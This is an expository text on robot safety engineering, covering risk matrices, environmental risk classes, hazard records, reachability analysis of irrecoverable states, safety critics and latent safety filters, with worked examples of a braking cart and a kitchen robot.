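The standard rates property damage differently, by cost alone. Damage to an $8,000 wooden floor falls into the lowest category, for losses under $100,000, whether or not anyone can restore the floor. Those limits suit weapons programmes, and the designer of a household robot would have to lower them. Even then, a scratched worktop that a joiner can sand smooth would have the same rating as a ruined heirloom of equal value.

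### What a severity-by-probability table leaves out

MIL-STD-882E combines its severity categories with levels of probability in a table, as many companies do with their own scales. Such tables, called risk matrices, usually have a traffic-light colour in each cell. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) opposes them and reports that more and more scientists, engineers and managers do too. The risk analyst Tony Cox began a long campaign against them more than a decade before the paper appeared.

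One of Cox's complaints is that a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. In a two-by-two matrix split at a yearly probability of 50% and a loss of €500, a 60% chance of losing €100 rates as medium because its probability is high. A 40% chance of losing €400 rates as low because both values are below the splits. But the expected losses are €60 and €160, so the matrix ranks the smaller risk higher.

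The problem is worst when mild accidents are common and severe ones are rare. A risk matrix can then do worse than picking at random. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that this pattern is quite common. A kitchen robot fits it, since it will often spill things but almost never burn down the house.

The risk consultant Talbot (2018) repeats Cox's list of faults but still defends matrices as a way to get timely results from a workshop and present complex data concisely. Cox himself proposed a minimum requirement, "weak consistency", under which every risk in the top band must be larger than every risk in the bottom band. The small table above meets it, since expected losses are all above €250 in the top cell and below €250 in the bottom cell. Its mistake was between low and medium. A matrix that meets the requirement can separate house fires from chipped plates,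 which is useful when there are two hundred hazards to assess, but it shouldn't be used to rank two hazards in neighbouring bands.

Even a well-drawn table has only two inputs, severity and probability. If damage from the untested floor product takes two years to show, a first year without complaints is no evidence that the product is harmless. The designer still has to enter a probability, and with no complaints on file "remote" looks reasonable. Once entered, it looks the same as a "remote" based on twenty years of accident records. The table also omits how long damage lasts. A €400 hob that a fitter replaces the next day and a €400 table that stays stained for good are in the same cell.

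### Six classes from environmental policy

A broader scheme comes from the German Advisory Council on Global Change, known as WBGU, which advises the German government. WBGU's *World in Transition* (1998) set out to classify global environmental risks and match each class with a strategy. The council kept extent of damage and probability and added six more criteria:

- certainty of assessment, meaning how well anyone knows the other values;
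- ubiquity, how widely the damage spreads;
- persistency, how long it lasts;
- reversibility, whether anyone can restore the earlier situation;
- delay between the first event and the damage;
- mobilisation, the potential for public conflict.

In 2002 Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn refined the scheme by dividing mobilisation into four parts, including unfair distribution and psychological stress. *Prometheus unbound*, an earlier account, notes that a delay can be physical, chemical or biological. All three can occur in a kitchen. The blanket heats up slowly, the floor product may slowly damage the wood, and mould may grow under boards that the robot leaves damp.

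The council used a decision tree instead of adding the criteria up into a score. Bundesregierung (2000), the German government's report to parliament on the scheme, reproduces the tree. A risk is "normal" if the damage is small, reversible and well understood, and multiplying probability by damage works well for such risks. A risk usually falls outside the normal area if the damage is especially persistent, widespread and irreversible, or if uncertainty is high, even if the other values look harmless. Multiplication is less suitable for these risks because a low probability can cancel out permanent damage.

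The council sorted the risks outside the normal area into six classes with names from Greek mythology. The last column lists robot examples that may correspond to these classes.

| Class | What defines it | Environmental or technical example | Possible robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Enormous damage, very low probability | Nuclear power stations | Robot breaks a gas pipe and the house explodes |
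| Cyclops | Damage fairly well known, probability largely unknown | Earthquakes | Robot mixes bleach and ammonia |
| Pythia | Damage and probability both uncertain | Instability of the West Antarctic ice sheet | Untested product on a wooden floor |
| Pandora | Persistent, widespread, irreversible effects, with harm often only suspected | Long-lived organic pollutants | Robots in many homes wash a long-lasting chemical down the drain |
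| Cassandra | Probable and serious, but so delayed that people ignore it | Climate change | Years of motor noise damage the user's hearing |
| Medusa | Public fear far exceeds experts' estimates | Electromagnetic fields | Users fear the robot's wireless signal |

Some of these distinctions help a robot designer decide what to study. Chemists know what the fumes from bleach and ammonia do, but nobody knows how often a household robot will find both bottles beside a sink, so the designer can study kitchens to find out. For the floor product, even the damage is uncertain, so the designer has to study what the product does to wood.

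The full set of classes fits autonomous systems badly, though. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) explains that the scheme leaves out small accidents that harm many people because the technology is so widely used, such as car accidents. Most accidents with household robots would be of this kind. The Medusa class concerns groundless fear of the robot, which is a matter for the manufacturer's public relations because it does not make any of the robot's states more dangerous.

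A hazard can also change class as people learn more about it, even if the hazard itself stays the same. If tests showed that the floor product ruins most floors after two years, it would move from Pythia towards Cassandra. The product enters the Pythia class only if someone has reason to suspect that it might harm wood. Without such a suspicion, the council's decision tree treats the risk as unknown and leads to general precautions before any of the six classes is considered.

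The criteria are more useful than the classes. The German government took a similar view in its report, finding the scheme valuable for criteria that go beyond the conventional treatment of risk.

### A hazard record with five fields

Klinke and Renn doubted whether busy risk managers could handle eight criteria, and a designer with two hundred hazards would also struggle to apply that many. Five fields cover what matters most for a robot. They describe only the harm, so the designer still needs to rate its probability separately.

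Severity is the worst harm that could realistically follow, and who or what would suffer it. Permanence is how long the harm lasts if nobody repairs it, and whether repair is possible. Latency has the same meaning as before. The fourth field records who can repair the harm, which the council's reversibility criterion does not specify. Confidence is how good the evidence is for the other four entries, with a reason.

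| Field | Hot pan falls on someone | Untested product on a wooden floor |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Serious: deep burns | Property only: anything from a dull finish to ruined boards |
| Permanence | Often lifelong scars | Unknown: sanding removes surface damage, but may not reach deeper damage |
| Latency | A second or two | Unknown: perhaps two years |
| Who can repair the harm | Doctors, in part; the robot cannot | Perhaps a floor fitter; the robot cannot |
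| Confidence | High: doctors have long experience of oil burns | Low: nobody has measured the effect after two years |

A rating of "unknown" has to stay in the record until someone finds out the actual value. If the designer enters a middle value just to complete the form, the floor product looks like an ordinary moderate hazard, and people reading the record will no longer see a reason to test it.

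The fourth field needs to name who in particular would repair the damage, not just a trade. A floor fitter can sand a damaged floor, but an owner who does not notice the damage will not call one. For spilled water, the entry would be "the robot, within a few minutes", provided the robot has a cloth and has detected the spill.

The designer should consider severity and latency together. For a single accident, it is right to rank the pan far ahead of the floor on severity alone. But by the time one floor first shows damage, the robots may have harmed many others.

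## Computing which states are irrecoverable when the dynamics are known

Designers can use a severity rating to see which failures matter most, but not when it becomes too late to prevent them. If they know the dynamics, they can compute this by working backwards from the failure set.

### Working backwards from the failure set

Suppose a cart is rolling straight towards the edge of a loading dock. It moves in steps of one second, and before each step it can keep its speed or cut it by 1 m/s. Its top speed is 4 m/s. The state consists of the cart's speed and its distance to the edge in whole metres. The failure set contains every state in which the cart is past the edge, so a cart that stops exactly at the edge has not failed.

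A cart moving at 3 m/s that brakes before every step covers 2 m, then 1 m, and then stands still, so it needs 3 m to stop. Its state is therefore irrecoverable if it has less than 3 m left. At speed v, the cart needs (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres.

This formula is easy to find because braking is obviously the cart's best action. Most systems have no obvious best action, but a backward calculation can do without one:

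1. Mark every state in the failure set.
2. Mark every other state whose available actions all lead to states that already have a mark.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.

The marked states outside the failure set are the irrecoverable ones. Each unmarked state has at least one action that leads to another unmarked state, so the system can stay out of the failure set indefinitely.

In the first round, the computer marks the state with the cart 1 m from the edge at 3 m/s, because the cart will move at least 2 m. If the cart is 2 m from the edge at the same speed, braking keeps it on the dock but leaves it at the edge, moving at 2 m/s. The computer also marked that state in the first round, so in the second round it marks the state that leads to it. The table shows the round in which the computer marks each state, with R for recoverable states.

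| Speed | 0 m | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m | 6 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | R | R | R | R | R | R | R |
| 2 m/s | 1 | R | R | R | R | R | R |
| 3 m/s | 1 | 1 | 2 | R | R | R | R |
| 4 m/s | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | R |

The fourth round adds no states, so the calculation stops. The number of the round that adds a state is also that state's k, the number of steps within which failure is certain. Stopping early is dangerous because it can make irrecoverable states look recoverable. After two rounds, for example, the cart 5 m from the edge at 4 m/s would look recoverable, although it is certain to go over the edge in the third step.

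The calculation also shows which actions are still acceptable in each state. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, define an action as safe if it cannot lead to a marked state. At 3 m/s, the cart can safely coast for a second only if it is at least 6 m from the edge, because it must have 3 m left afterwards. Between 3 m and 5 m, braking is the only safe action. Hans and colleagues call a state "safe" only if no single wrong action can make damage unavoidable, so by their definition the cart's state at this speed is "safe" only at 6 m or more.

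### Viability kernels, inevitable collisions and reachable tubes

Several fields developed this calculation under different names. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin called the set of all recoverable states the viability kernel. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) applies his theory to keeping an ecosystem within acceptable limits, and shows that the set of unmarked states shrinks towards the kernel while always containing it. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) computes the kernel by starting with every state-action pair that does not fail immediately, then repeatedly removing the pairs that lead out of the remaining states until nothing changes.

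In robotics, an irrecoverable state in which the failure is a collision is called an "inevitable collision state", a term Fraichard and Asama introduced in *Inevitable collision states*. The definition accounts for the motion of both the robot and the obstacles. LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a network of corridors. The plane cannot stop in mid-air, so every state inside the cave may be irrecoverable, along with the states outside from which it can no longer avoid flying in. A car in a dead-end alley, however, can stop and stay there, so although it is stuck, it never has to enter the failure set.

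A robot has infinitely many possible future movements, so a program cannot try them all. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* (Althoff, Althoff and colleagues) explains that practical checkers try a limited number of manoeuvres, mainly ones that end with the robot at a standstill. If any of these avoids every obstacle, the state is recoverable. Otherwise, the checker treats a collision as inevitable, although an untried manoeuvre might have avoided it. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) enlarges the obstacles in the state space instead of sampling manoeuvres.

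Control engineers mostly use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which does the backward calculation in continuous time by solving a partial differential equation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a backward reachable set, which contains the states that lead to failure exactly at the end of the horizon, from a backward reachable tube, which contains those that lead to failure at any time within it. A designer usually needs the tube, because the set can leave out a state from which a car skids across the centre line but is back in its lane when the horizon ends. The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that, for a failure set that does not change over time, the states outside the tube converge to the viability kernel as the horizon grows.

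### The safety value function

Marks give only a yes or no for each state. A safety value function also gives the margin. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, define it by a recursion:

V(s) = min{ l(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Here s is the present state, a is an action, and f(s, a) is the state that follows. The safety margin l(s) is negative inside the failure set. For the cart, it is the distance to the edge. The maximum selects the action that leads to the best outcome. The minimum keeps the worst margin along the way, because a large margin later cannot make up for a failure now.

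When the cart is 5 m from the edge and moving at 3 m/s, its present margin is 5 m. Braking takes it to 3 m from the edge at 2 m/s, where it needs one more metre to stop, so the value of that next state is 2. The value of the starting state is the smaller of 5 and 2, which means the cart can stop 2 m short of the edge. If it starts 2 m from the edge at the same speed, the value is −1, because it overshoots by a metre even with full braking. A state is irrecoverable if its margin l(s) is not negative but its value V(s) is.

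To compute V, the computer sets it equal to l everywhere, then applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing. For the cart this takes three rounds, as before. A cart that overshoots the dock by 1 m falls just as far as one that overshoots by 5 m, so the sign of V matters more than its size, which depends on the margin the designer chose.

### When the brakes may fail

So far, each action has had one definite result. Now suppose that one of the cart's braking steps may fail, and nobody knows which. A failure is worst at the first step, when the cart is fastest. From 3 m/s, the cart then covers 3 m, 2 m and 1 m, so it needs 6 m to stop instead of 3 m. If the failure happens one step later, the cart needs 5 m. The state now needs a third variable to record whether the failure has already happened.

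Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, add such events to the recursion as a disturbance w:

V(s) = min{ l(s), maxₐ min_w V(f(s, a, w)) }

The inner minimum gives the worst disturbance for each action, and the system chooses the action with the best worst-case result. The disturbance can represent a gust of wind, another vehicle, or an error in the model, such as unmeasured friction. A state is now marked if every action has at least one possible result in the marked set. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a game against an opponent who responds instantly to each control choice. The opponent represents the worst possible disturbance, such as the worst gust, even though wind does not act deliberately.

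The result depends heavily on which disturbances the designer treats as possible. At 3 m/s, each additional brake failure adds 3 m to the distance the cart needs to stop, so two failures make it 9 m and three make it 12 m. If the designer sets no limit on the number of failures, the brakes may never work, so every state in which the cart is moving is irrecoverable, however far away the edge is. Althoff and colleagues describe a similar problem for a robot in a pedestrian zone, which has to stop and wait in too many situations because anyone might step in front of it.

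Probabilities offer a way out. Suppose each braking attempt fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. At 3 m/s, a cart that always brakes has these chances of going over the edge:

| Distance to the edge | Chance of going over |
|---|---|
| 3 m | 3.0% |
| 4 m | 2.0% |
| 5 m | 1.02% |
| 6 m | 0.04% |

A designer who tolerates a 5% risk can set the boundary at 3 m, while one who tolerates 1% needs 6 m. But these figures depend on failures being independent. If a worn cable causes them, one failure makes the next much more likely, and the risk at 6 m is higher than the table shows.

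Althoff and colleagues likewise replace the yes-or-no classification of inevitable collision states with a collision probability. In each short interval they count only the most dangerous pedestrian, so they calculate a lower bound on the true probability. If three people each have an independent 10% chance of colliding with the robot, the method gives 10%, while the true probability is 27%. A designer who compares this bound with a risk limit will accept some states that exceed the limit.

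### Control barrier functions

Designers can sometimes avoid computing the whole recoverable set by proving that a smaller set of states is recoverable and keeping the system inside it. A control barrier function is a formula h(s) that provides such a proof. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s.

In the discrete-time version that Tan and colleagues use, h must be negative throughout the failure set. From every state where h(s) ≥ 0, some action must also lead to a state where h is at least (1 − α)h(s), with 0 < α ≤ 1. With these actions, h can shrink but need never become negative, so checking one step from each such state is enough to prove that the system can avoid failure indefinitely.

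For the cart, the rule "keep 3 m away for each m/s of speed" corresponds to h = distance − 3v. Braking at speed v changes h by 4 − v, which is never negative at speeds up to 4 m/s, so the rule passes the check. However, the rule is stricter than necessary, since it requires 9 m at 3 m/s when 3 m is enough.

A rule requiring 1.5 m of distance for each m/s of speed would also allow only recoverable states, but it fails the check. From 6 m at 4 m/s, which the rule allows, braking takes the cart to 3 m at 3 m/s, where the rule requires 4.5 m. The cart can still stop in time, so a failed check does not show that a state is irrecoverable.

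Finding a suitable h is the hard part, because h has to respect the machine's limits. Ames and colleagues give a simple way to correct a controller's commands with a barrier function, but this simple version assumes unlimited control. A cart with unlimited braking could stop anywhere, so it would have no irrecoverable states.

### Cost and recent progress

A computer usually solves these problems on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 31 points per variable, the grid has about 920,000 points for four variables, 890 million for six, and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ for thirteen, the number of variables in a common model of a four-rotor drone.

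The grid can also introduce errors. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a viability kernel computed on a grid may include irrecoverable states. If a cell for the cart covers distances from 2 m to 4 m and the computer checks only the midpoint, it will wrongly class 2 m at 3 m/s as recoverable. The paper's own method errs on the safe side at any grid resolution. A finer grid reduces the error, as *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) notes, but requires more computation.

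Because computing the irrecoverable states took minutes to hours, engineers have usually done it in advance and let the robot look up the answer. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, object that the stored answer is out of date as soon as the wind or the obstacles change. On one workstation graphics card, their program solves a standard three-variable pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds and a four-variable one in 16, so a robot can recompute the answer while it moves. They built it for at most four variables, which could be enough for a simple model of the sliding pan that tracks the position and speed of the pan and of the robot's gripper along one line.

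For larger systems, engineers exploit the structure of the equations. Bansal and colleagues report that splitting the equations into smaller coupled parts made the calculation possible for drone models with six and ten variables. For linear systems, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) gives inner and outer bounds, and the computation required grows only polynomially with system size.

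Neural networks can handle more variables because they approximate V without storing a grid. In the tests below, the engineers knew the equations, whereas in other work the network learns the dynamics from data or images. On an 80-variable benchmark where the task is to reach a target, Feng and colleagues' network wrongly predicted success for about 2.1% of the states that fail. The correct answer is known because the benchmark's equations split into simple parts, which is seldom true of a real robot.

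In a harder test, a drone whose state has 13 variables had to fly through a gate. Feng and colleagues could certify only 3.65% of all starting states, allowing at most 1% of the certified states to fail. Two competing methods certified none. Most of the other states are irrecoverable, since a drone that starts in a random state will usually break the limit on its vertical speed. But the network also rejected about 20% of the states from which its own policy succeeded.

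Overall error rates can hide serious mistakes. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared their solver with an earlier one, MPC-DeepReach, on a 40-variable problem. Contract2Reach's controller failed in 3.04% of the states that its solver classed as safe, compared with only 0.25% for MPC-DeepReach. They also examined the boundary between safe and unsafe states in 100 two-dimensional slices of the state space. MPC-DeepReach drew the wrong number of boundary curves in 72 slices and no boundary at all in 9, while Contract2Reach drew the wrong number in 27 and always drew a boundary. These slices fill a negligible part of the 40-dimensional space, so errors there hardly affect the overall rate, but a robot that does the same few tasks every day may spend most of its time in such a small region.

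### An answer for one model

Even an exact solution holds only for the model the designer used. A cart that cuts its speed by 1 m/s at the start of each second, before it moves, needs 3 m to stop from 3 m/s. In LaValle's version, the cart brakes smoothly at 1 m/s² and needs v²/2, or 4.5 m. A cart that moves first and brakes at the end of each second needs 6 m. At 4 m from the edge, the state is therefore recoverable in the first model and irrecoverable in the other two, although the speed falls by 1 m/s every second in all three. Finding out which model is right takes a few test stops with the real cart, not more computing. Nakamura and colleagues make the same point about learned models, where a robot can be guaranteed to avoid failure only within its own representation of the world.

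Designers can use the disturbance to allow for such errors. Feng and colleagues did this for a small racing car whose control loop had a delay of about 50 milliseconds. The car completed ten laps without a collision when it used a safety filter based on their value function, but collided three times in the first lap without the filter. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the car ran on one track at no more than 1.5 m/s and was located by motion-capture cameras.

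Measuring the unknown quantity is often better than allowing for every possible value. Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues (2025), in *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty*, simulated two robot arms passing a box of unknown weight and friction between them. Simulating the whole task for every combination would take too long, so they simulated it once with likely values. They then retested only the two riskiest moments, when the grip was closest to slipping and when a motor was closest to its limit, with 2,304 combinations of weight and friction.

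If the average risk is too high, the robot can first make a careful test movement to learn more about the box. The method is fast, but a heavier box might slip at a moment that looked harmless in the first simulation. The average risk can also be low even when a few combinations are certain to fail.

The same approach could work for the blanket on the heater if the designer adds the blanket's temperature to the state. Half an hour is 1,800 one-second steps, which is manageable for such a small model. The calculation cannot start for the untested floor product because nobody can yet write down f, the rule that gives the next state.

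## Learning which states are irrecoverable from data

Nobody can write down the dynamics f for an open bag of sweets, and the failure set is also hard to define because "spilled" has no simple formula in positions and speeds. A robot can learn both from recordings in which people have marked the failures. It then has to work out which earlier states made those failures unavoidable, and its answer depends on which failures the recordings contain and how far ahead the method predicts.

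### Penalising failures a few steps ahead

The method that Thomas and colleagues published in 2022 learns only the dynamics f, and the engineer defines the failure set. Several neural networks learn from the data collected so far to predict the next state. The program starts from states the robot has visited, predicts ten steps ahead and applies the penalty C wherever a prediction enters the failure set. A policy trained on these predictions can learn, with fewer real failures, to avoid the states just before a failure. The robot then collects more data with the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

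In simulated walking and running, this method caused far fewer failures than several methods that learn without a model, and it performed the tasks comparably well. The safety proof doesn't cover the version tested, because it assumes that the program uses the worst of the networks' predictions. The experiments used the average, which worked better, probably because the worst case made the robot too cautious to explore.

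### Safety critics

A safety critic is a network that estimates how likely failure is to follow from a given action in a given state. It learns separately from the network that estimates reward, so the robot can reject a profitable action because it is too risky. In SQRL, an early method of this kind, the critic Q learns from the rule

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ Q(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if the constraint is violated now and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The robot rejects any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Recovery RL, a related method, switches to a separately trained recovery policy when the critic predicts danger.

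The risk threshold is hard to choose. Nakamura and colleagues tested SQRL on a simulated arm that had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. With a threshold of 0.1, the arm knocked a block over in 28% of runs and left the task unfinished in 4%. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduced the accidents only to 22% of runs, and the arm left the task unfinished in 70%.

Q also isn't a true probability, because the discount factor γ shrinks the risk of later failures. If failure is certain but k steps away, Q is γᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and a certain failure 230 steps away, Q is just below 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 doesn't flag the state. For a robot that acts ten times a second, 230 steps take only 23 seconds.

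### Learning whether the robot can get back

Some methods learn whether the robot can return to where it started. Leave No Trace, an early example, has the robot try to return and calls for help if it fails. Later "reversibility-aware" methods estimate from the robot's own experience which actions it cannot undo.

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents PAINT, a method that uses labels from a person. PAINT treats a state as irreversible if the robot cannot get back to its starting states unaided, for example after pushing an object off the table. Once the robot enters such a state, every later state is also irreversible until someone intervenes. A person can therefore find the first irreversible state by binary search, judging the middle of the recording and then the middle of whichever half contains the change. A recording of 10,000 steps needs about 14 labels.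 In simulated tasks with objects, PAINT needed about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

This kind of label is useful when harm is slow because it marks the moment the change becomes irreversible, however much later the harm appears. But the person labelling has to recognise that moment. Someone who sees a shiny floor halfway through the recording and answers "still reversible" also gives that label to every earlier state, including the one in which the product soaked in.

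### Latent safety filters

Engineers can also run the safety recursion inside a world model, a learned model that predicts the results of actions. Nakamura and colleagues call the result a latent safety filter. An encoder network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and another network predicts the next latent state for each action. A failure classifier, trained on labelled images, replaces the safety margin l. Reinforcement learning then approximates the safety value function by trying out actions in the world model, where a spill does no damage. When the robot is in use, the filter overrides any proposed action whose predicted next state has too low a safety value.

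In the main test, a robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data consisted of 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifts without a spill and 150 of lifts with one. One researcher labelled them in about two and a half hours, because the task only required finding the frame in each recording where the failure began.

The researchers then deliberately trained a poor controller that lifted the bag by its closed end. It spilled sweets in 73.4% of its 15 runs, and the filter reduced this to 26.4%. Three of the four remaining failures spilled only one sweet each. A good controller spilled one sweet in total with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely, but the improvement is large.

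Another test shows that the filter can detect both irrecoverable states and visible failures. In one run of the simulated block task, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen over. The value function was already negative at step 14, when they had just begun to tip.

In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) train a filter that takes a picture of the unwanted outcome as an input, so a user can add a new failure to the failure set without retraining. A homeowner could show the robot a picture of a blanket on a heater, but could not use a photograph to specify failures that aren't visible, such as toxic fumes or damage that is still inside wood.

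### Failures missing from the training data

A world model can predict only the kinds of outcome it has learned about. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that had to avoid two areas, one of which the car never entered in the recordings. When they had the model predict a drive into that area, the car "teleported" to a safe place in the predicted images.

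Such errors are especially harmful in a safety calculation because the recursion picks the action with the best predicted outcome, so one false escape route is enough to make an irrecoverable state look recoverable. Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues left right turns out of the training data, their filter classed states as irrecoverable if only a right turn could prevent a collision. This caution restricts what the robot can do, but overlooking a failure can cause an accident.

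Seo and colleagues address this by treating unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state. If the networks disagree more than chance would explain, the state is probably out of distribution, meaning that the training data contain little like it. The researchers set the disagreement threshold using recordings held back from training. They add everything above it to the failure set and run the recursion as before. The filter therefore also keeps the robot out of states from which it could no longer avoid unfamiliar situations.

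Researchers compared filters on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failed | Neither failed nor finished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Avoids known failures | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Trained only on successful runs, avoids anything unfamiliar | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Avoids known failures and anything unfamiliar | 20% | 8% | 38% |

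The third row shows that detecting unfamiliar states is a poor substitute for examples of failure. The last filter used both and did best, but it overrode more than a third of the robot's actions.

A robot that keeps learning can reduce this drawback. The method of Eisele and colleagues also keeps the robot away from uncertain states, but it uses the data the robot collects to reduce the model's uncertainty, so the filter can be less restrictive in the next round. On two simulated robots, the method reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established methods. The robot needs some initial data.

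The threshold's statistical guarantee limits how often the filter classes familiar situations as unfamiliar, but it doesn't limit how many unfamiliar ones the filter misses. Seo and colleagues also point out that a prediction can be wrong even when the situation is familiar.

### Wrong predictions in familiar-looking scenes

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this weakness with a simulated car that drove onto a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks all made similar wrong predictions, so their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

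Cao and Bansal's own filter measures the errors directly at each step by comparing the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It then searches the neighbourhood of the next prediction for the state with the lowest safety value, and uses that value to decide whether to intervene. The search widens as recent errors grow, up to a fixed limit. In the simulation, this made the filter intervene early enough to steer the car round the obstacle.

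They also tested it in 480 runs with a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing one. But the method can respond only after an error appears, so it would not help with the floor product. If the model predicts a shiny floor after mopping and the camera shows one, the error is zero, and it may stay zero for two years.

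Sometimes the sensors don't provide the necessary information. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72 °C. A filter that used an ordinary camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. When the filter also used an infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time.

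Overall accuracy can hide this problem. A simple classifier using the ordinary camera classified 87% of the wax images correctly, but when safe and overheated images counted equally, its accuracy was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In another test, the robot poured from an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill once it had happened, but not whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model estimated the chance of a spill at below 20%. Adding a touch sensor reduced these mistakes to one.

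Kim and colleagues found that using the extra sensor only during training also made the robot safer, though more cautious. A manufacturer could therefore train on a few robots with infrared cameras and sell robots without them, but it would still have to know in advance that temperature matters.

Even with good sensors, a safety filter can fail if its encoder discards what they measure. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), training an encoder to make its next latent state predictable does not force it to keep the information that control needs. In an extreme case, an encoder that turned every image into the same list of numbers would make prediction perfect but the filter useless.

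### How discounting hides late harm

With a discount factor of 0.99, an event k steps away has a weight of 0.99ᵏ. Suppose the kitchen robot has dropped a blanket on a heater, a door has locked behind it and nobody else is at home. The blanket will catch fire in an hour, which is 36,000 steps at ten steps a second, so the fire has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵⁷.

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) calls discounting a heuristic, and traces its use for keeping endless sums finite back to the mathematician Richard Bellman. A safety value function contains no sum, since it records only the worst margin, but learning it without a discount causes a different problem. Suppose a parked robot has a margin of 5 m and can stay where it is. Its value should be 5. The undiscounted recursion becomes V = min{5, V}, which is also true for V = −3, so a network that starts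 with this wrong estimate may never correct it. Latent safety filters therefore use a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min{ l(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

For the parked robot, the only solution is now V = 5. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues after each step. With γ = 0.99, an episode lasts 100 steps on average, or ten seconds for the kitchen robot, so anything that happens much later has little effect on the result.

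If the margin is +1 until the failure and −1 from then on, a state where failure is certain in k steps has a discounted value of 1 − 2γᵏ, so later failures produce higher values. Without discounting, the value would be −1 in every row of this table.

| Failure that the robot can no longer prevent | Steps away | Value with γ = 0.99 | Value with γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling pan hits the floor in 0.4 seconds | 4 | −0.92 | −1.00 |
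| Blanket catches fire in a minute | 600 | 1.00 | −0.88 |
| Blanket catches fire in an hour | 36,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Floor damage appears in two years | about 600 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With γ = 0.99, the value is positive when failure is 69 or more steps away. A robot that needs a minute to get back to the heater would receive its first warning less than seven seconds before the fire. Nakamura and colleagues used γ = 0.9999, which would warn this robot early enough, but a state an hour before the fire would still count as almost perfectly safe.

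Some forms of discounting preserve the sign of the value. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) multiplies the margin by a positive factor that shrinks over time, so a negative margin stays negative. This is correct in theory, but with γ = 0.99, a state certain to lead to a fire in an hour would have a value of about −10⁻¹⁵⁷ and a state that is safe forever would have a value of 0, and no neural network is accurate enough to tell them apart.

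Feng and colleagues avoid discounting by calculating backwards over a limited period, which gives full weight to harm within that period and none to later harm. If the failure set includes "blanket on heater" itself, the failure comes within a second or two of the robot letting go, so any of these discount factors will work. Adding early signs to the failure set in this way works only for harm whose early signs people already know.

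### Why a longer horizon is no simple cure

One way to account for harm beyond the prediction horizon is to extend the horizon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) tested this on a simulated four-legged robot. Their critic predicts whether the robot will get through the next H steps without a failure such as a fall. They trained it on flat ground, then tested it on flat and uneven ground with stronger pushes.

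A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. A longer horizon gave earlier warning up to a point, but at 50 steps performance tended to get worse, especially under stronger pushes. Ju and colleagues explain that a longer horizon makes the training labels noisier, since much can happen between a stumble and a fall. The critic also fits the training conditions too closely and becomes too cautious when they change. It then intervenes more, which slows the robot and can make it fail more often.

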